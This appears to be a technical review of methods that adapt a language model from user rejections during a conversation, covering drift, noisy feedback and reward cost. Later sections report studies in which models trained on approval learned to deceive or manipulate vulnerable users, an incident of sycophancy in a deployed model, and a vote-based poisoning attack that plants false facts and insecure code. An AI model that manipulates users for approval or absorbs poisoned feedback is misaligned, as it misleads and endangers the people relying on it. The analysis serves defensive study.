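Between conversations, a short instruction such as "One sentence, no apology" takes about 25 bytes on disk, compared with 0.3 MB for an adapter. During a conversation, however, the instruction's few tokens take about 1 MB of GPU memory, more than the adapter.

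## Drift, forgetting and unreliable feedback

Learning from a user's rejection of an answer can make a model worse. The update may make another bad answer more likely, many updates in a row may damage abilities the user still needs, and the user may have rejected a good answer.

### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one answer less likely must make others more likely. ROSA's target policy raises the probability of every other answer by the same factor, but a real update only approximates the target and may spread the probability differently.

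Suppose the user rejects option $u$. A gradient step that lowers $\ln\pi_u$ changes the options' scores, from which the model computes their probabilities, by

$$\Delta z_u=-\eta\,(1-\pi_u),\qquad \Delta z_v=\eta\,\pi_v\;\;\text{for } v\neq u$$

where $\pi_v$ is the probability of option $v$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The likeliest remaining option gets the largest increase. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the result the squeezing effect. The likeliest of the other options gains probability, but unlikely options tend to lose some, even though nobody rejected them. The effect is worst when the rejected option was itself unlikely.

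Suppose the librarian would accept only a short notice, but the model writes a rhyming one, which had a probability of 0.02. The table shows ROSA's target for $\beta=1$ and the result of ROSA's step if each notice has its own adjustable score.

| Notice | Before | Target | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.700 | 0.709 | 0.750 |
| Apologetic | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.174 |
| Short | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
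| Rhyming | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

The librarian was right to reject the rhyming notice, but the update made the short notice less likely and the formal one more likely. The divergence from the librarian's ideal policy rises from 2.53 to 2.72, whereas an exact update would have reduced it. If the model had written the formal notice instead, the same calculation would have raised the probability of the short notice from 0.08 to 0.13.

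Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain a problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When researchers collect the pairs in advance, long training can make even the preferred answers less likely. People or other models wrote the answers in these pairs, so the model being trained often gives them low probability. ROSA's rejected answers, by contrast, come from the model itself, so they tend to have higher probability.

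This defence of ROSA is good but incomplete. A long solution probably contains a few word pieces that the model gave a low probability, and most of ROSA's change falls on those. At each one, the update favours the model's usual choice, which doesn't help if that choice has also been failing.

Training only on wrong answers can work very well. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer in 1, 8 or 256 independent tries.

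| Training | 1 try | 8 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

Learning only from wrong answers raised first-try accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and kept the model's answers about as varied as before. Learning only from right answers made the answers much less varied, which lowers accuracy when the model gets many tries.

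Zhu and colleagues explain this with nearly the same equation as Ren and Sutherland, but they count the extra boost for likely options as an advantage, because the model's existing preferences are a good guide to which alternatives are plausible. The two papers differ mainly on whether the model's next choice is good. It often is in maths, but for a librarian with unusual taste it may well be another notice of the kind that most people like.

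Zhu and colleagues' loss multiplies both score changes by $\pi_u$, so rejecting an option with a probability of 0.02 has very little effect. But that factor cancels in ROSA's formula, so an unlikely answer gets a full-sized step.

Wei and colleagues cite this work to answer the worry that penalising one wrong answer might promote other random ones. It's a fair reply about nonsense answers, but the experiment was very different from a conversation because Zhu and colleagues combined wrong answers to many problems in each update and tested the model on new problems, whereas ROSA updates on one answer and retries the same problem. The results with several tries, which are closer to ROSA's setting, were mixed. On MATH, the gain shrank from 12.5 points at one try to 1.7 at eight, but on AIME 2025 it grew from 3.9 to 6.2.

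Newer work mostly supports keeping negative examples but controlling them better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing in DPO to "easy" rejected answers whose gradients stay too large, rather than to learning from rejected answers in general. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random mistakes. This favours ROSA, since a capable model's own wrong answers are often near misses.

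*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) is more cautious, noting that many methods reverse the sign of the learning rate and so lose the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent. A simple safeguard for ROSA might be to scale the change at each word piece by its probability, as Zhu and colleagues' loss does. It would also help to know whether ROSA's answers become more alike over ten turns, which would be a sign of squeezing.

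### Twenty turns and ten updates

To test for drift, Wei and colleagues extended ROSA's conversations from 10 to 20 turns, using Qwen3-0.6B on MATH.

| Problems solved by turn (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 19.4 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| ROSA | 25.8 | 50.2 | 57.4 | 64.8 |

These scores can't fall, because a problem solved once still counts as solved even if the model gets worse. The share of remaining problems that the model solves is a better measure. With ROSA, the model solved 14% of them in turns 11 to 15 and 17% in turns 16 to 20, compared with 3% and 0% without adaptation. It is therefore very unlikely that the adapted model had drifted badly.

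The results for the earlier turns are harder to interpret. ROSA solved nearly as many problems in turns 6 to 10 as in the first five, although Wei and colleagues describe it elsewhere as making rapid corrections first and small refinements later. The figures also don't fit well with ROSA's reported average of 6.9 turns, which would require most of the successes between turns 6 and 10 to come at turn 6.

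In a separate retention test, Wei and colleagues updated the same model ten times in a row on maths problems it hadn't solved. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, went from 51.03% to 51.36%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, went from 18.2037 to 18.2045. Both changes are negligible. If the librarian asks an unrelated question after a frustrating series of notices, the leftover updates probably won't make the answer less accurate.

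Wei and colleagues also report an average KL divergence of only 0.001 from the original model, which seems too small to explain ROSA's gain of 25 percentage points in the share of problems solved. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies with a KL divergence of $D$ differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability of any outcome. If each of nine retries had a divergence of 0.001, the total would be 0.009, and the share of problems solved could rise by at most 7 percentage points.

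The 0.001 must therefore measure something other than whole answers to maths problems. It may be an average per word piece, which would add up to 0.5 over an answer of 500 pieces. Or Wei and colleagues may have measured it on unrelated text, where the adapter has little effect. That would be good news, because the updates would have changed the answers to the problem while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

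ROSA2's figures suggest larger changes than ROSA's. With Qwen3-8B on MATH, Wei and colleagues report a "policy shift" of 0.142 at turn 1, 0.051 at turn 5 and 0.008 at turn 10. If this is also a KL divergence, the shift at turn 1 alone is 142 times the figure for ten ROSA updates.

ROSA2's parameter updates became about 17 times smaller over ten turns, which is reassuring. If they shrink at a steady rate, all the updates after the first add up to less than three times the length of the first, so the adapter can't drift far. But part of the decline may come from solved problems leaving the experiment, and the updates might not shrink the same way if a user keeps changing the request.

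None of these tests would detect a change in manner. A model can keep its MMLU score while becoming more long-winded or more likely to agree with the user.

### What a reset throws away

In their standard protocols, ROSA and ROSA2 discard their updates when a task ends. Damage from a bad update, such as one caused by a mistaken click, therefore ends with the task and never reaches another user. The disadvantage is that useful updates are lost too, so the librarian has to reject the formal notice again next week.

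Only the BigCodeBench-Hard experiment tests the effect of keeping ROSA's updates. Keeping them raised the share of tasks solved from 14% to 16%, and also learning from accepted programs raised it to 19%. If Wei and colleagues used all 148 tasks in the benchmark, keeping the updates added about three solved tasks and learning from accepted programs added about four more, so either gain could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish long-term retention.

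The experiment is more informative about stability. The model solved 16% of tasks, so about 124 failed, and each failure would have produced at least nine updates. The persistent adapter therefore went through more than 1,000 updates, and the model still did slightly better than with resets. That is a much harder test of stability than ten updates, although Wei and colleagues don't report what happened to the model's other abilities.

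Learning from acceptances could make answers less varied over time, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They found a better balance by giving right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, which kept first-try accuracy at 76.6% and the score after 256 tries at 96.7%. ROSA weights both equally, which may be fine for one conversation but risky over months.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested persistence more thoroughly, using SDPO and simulated users. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B over 1,500 interactions, introducing a new preference every 500. The model learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones. All three were compatible, so the test doesn't cover preferences that conflict across tasks, such as those of a librarian who wants short notices but long grant applications.

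Their other experiment, in which a user's preferences reversed, shows that a model can unlearn a persistent lesson if it gets enough new feedback. SDPO had clearly adapted to a simulated user after 50 interactions, which a librarian who writes one notice a week would take almost a year to provide. A written preference is much quicker to correct. Fast-Slow Training also keeps such lessons in text to limit drift in the parameters.

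### The cost of a wrong verdict

ROSA's guarantees assume that the user never rejects an acceptable answer. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an answer and the user's ideal policy assigns it probability $q$, rejecting the answer changes the divergence by $\ln Z+q/\beta$, where $Z=1-(1-e^{-1/\beta})\,p$ as before.

Suppose the librarian likes a notice but rejects it by clicking the wrong button. The model gave that notice a probability of 0.2, and the librarian's ideal policy gives it 0.5. With $\beta=1$, $\ln Z$ is about −0.135, so the divergence rises by 0.36. Correctly rejecting an equally likely notice would lower the divergence by only 0.135, so offsetting one mistake takes about three correct rejections.

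Smaller values of $\beta$ make this much worse. The last column gives the share of rejections that would have to be wrong to cancel the average gain, calculated with the same $p$ and $q$.

| $\beta$ | Correct rejection | Wrong rejection | Break-even share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.22 | +1.78 | 11% |
| 1 | −0.14 | +0.36 | 27% |
| 1.75 | −0.09 | +0.19 | 32% |

In the ROSA experiments, small values of $\beta$ often gave faster early gains and similar final accuracy. But an automatic checker gave the feedback and applied the same rule every time, so the experiments couldn't show the harm a small $\beta$ might do when feedback is inconsistent. A larger $\beta$ looks safer with real users.

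For long answers, $p$ and $q$ are both tiny, so the formula gives almost no change in either direction. The harm then comes mostly from shared parameters, since an update that penalizes one good short notice may make all short notices less likely.

A user's mistaken acceptances also matter if the system learns from them. With a reward of +1, accepting a wrong answer that had probability 0.2 raises the divergence by $\ln(1+1.718\times0.2)$, about 0.30. In the standard protocol, an acceptance ends the conversation.

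Neither paper tests the effect of deliberately wrong verdicts. Reversing 10% or 20% of the checker's rewards would be easy, and would give better evidence of how ROSA would work with real people than another maths benchmark would.

### Does rewriting the feedback filter out errors?

Wei and colleagues say that ROSA2's text step protects the parameter update from noisy feedback. Their evidence is the two rewritten complaints discussed earlier and a test on MT-Bench that measured win rates against the model's single-turn answers. In that test, GPT-5.2 played the user and decided when to accept an answer.

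| Method | Turns to acceptance | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 4.8 | 62.3 |
| TextGrad | 3.5 | 71.5 |
| ROSA | 3.8 | 75.5 |
| ROSA2 | 2.1 | 85.4 |

ROSA2 needs far fewer turns, and its win rate is 23.1 points higher than that of ordinary conversation, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. This is useful evidence that the combination works on open-ended requests, but Wei and colleagues don't add any mistaken rejections, so it doesn't show whether the combination protects against errors. GPT-5.2 is also both the simulated user and the judge.

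The algorithm has no step at which the critic could overrule a verdict. The text step and the adapter step both start from the same answer and the same −1, so a wrong rejection misleads both, and combining them makes errors more damaging just as it makes good feedback more effective. If the earlier conversation has raised the probability of the librarian's short notice to 0.64, and the librarian rejects the notice by accident, an exact adapter step lowers that probability to 0.40. The critic also responds to the rejection, by asking for more detail. If that instruction divides the odds of the short notice by six, the probability would fall from 0.64 to 0.23 with the instruction alone, and to 0.10 with both changes.

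The paper's introduction describes a different arrangement, in which the text step produces both the refined instruction and an "internal adaptation signal". The critic could then filter out some errors, for example by setting the reward to zero and cancelling both updates if the librarian clicked thumbs-down but wrote "Perfect, thanks". But if the critic misread the feedback, the error would affect the parameters as well as the text. The system would be safer if it asked the librarian what they meant when the click and the message disagreed, or had a separate model check the critic's judgment.

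### How noisy real feedback is

People rarely give feedback in the form these methods expect. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for implicit feedback in two large collections of real conversations and tried to train on it. Using what users asked for, rather than only whether they were unhappy, improved performance on MT-Bench's short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt. When a user complains after making a vague request, the complaint may reflect a problem with the request more than with the answer.

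To measure how much this noise affects SDPO, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on conversations selected for signs of feedback and another on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
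| Hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Random conversations gave about half the gain on the first two benchmarks and slightly lowered the score on hard prompts, which is encouraging for such messy data. SDPO has an advantage here because an irrelevant message produces almost no update. Averaging over 50,000 interactions also cancels many errors, whereas ROSA may have only one or two rejections to learn from.

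### Learning to please the user

Even perfectly reliable feedback can teach a model the wrong thing, because people sometimes reject true answers. Suppose a library's event room has a fire limit of 60 people, and the librarian asks whether it can hold 80. The model answers no, and the librarian rejects the answer. ROSA then makes that answer less likely, and ROSA2's critic may add an instruction to be more accommodating. In the theory, the librarian's ideal policy gives only answers the librarian would accept. If the librarian would accept only a yes, moving towards that false and dangerous answer counts as progress under the theorem.

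Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get approval. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else, so spot checks on typical users would miss the problem. Continued safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

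A milder failure occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model had looked good in offline evaluations and user trials, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

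ROSA's standard protocol is less exposed than either of these systems because it makes only a few updates, never rewards a flattering answer directly and resets afterwards. A permanent personal adapter would be more worrying. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiment had to learn to identify vulnerable users, but an adapter trained on one vulnerable person's approval would be fitted to that person from the start. It would be sensible to test such an adapter on factual questions where the user is known to be wrong, and not to count a high satisfaction score as a pass.

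### Updates shared between users

If a service trains one model on all its users' feedback, a few users can change the model for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user may be enough. The attacker prompts the model to choose at random between a harmless answer and a poisoned one, then upvotes the poisoned answer or downvotes the harmless one. When the developer later trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the poisoned answer to people who never saw the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to insert false facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

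Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback by itself. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret a user's reply, but they don't test this against an attacker. SDPO makes only small updates from irrelevant messages, but this doesn't protect against an attacker, who would write relevant ones.

For ROSA, the risk depends on who shares the adapter. The persistent version in the BigCodeBench-Hard experiment carried every update into the next task, which would be reasonable for one programmer, but on a public service the next task could come from a stranger. Giving each user a separate adapter would confine the attack to the attacker's own conversations, but the librarian would then learn nothing from the notices that other libraries had already rejected.
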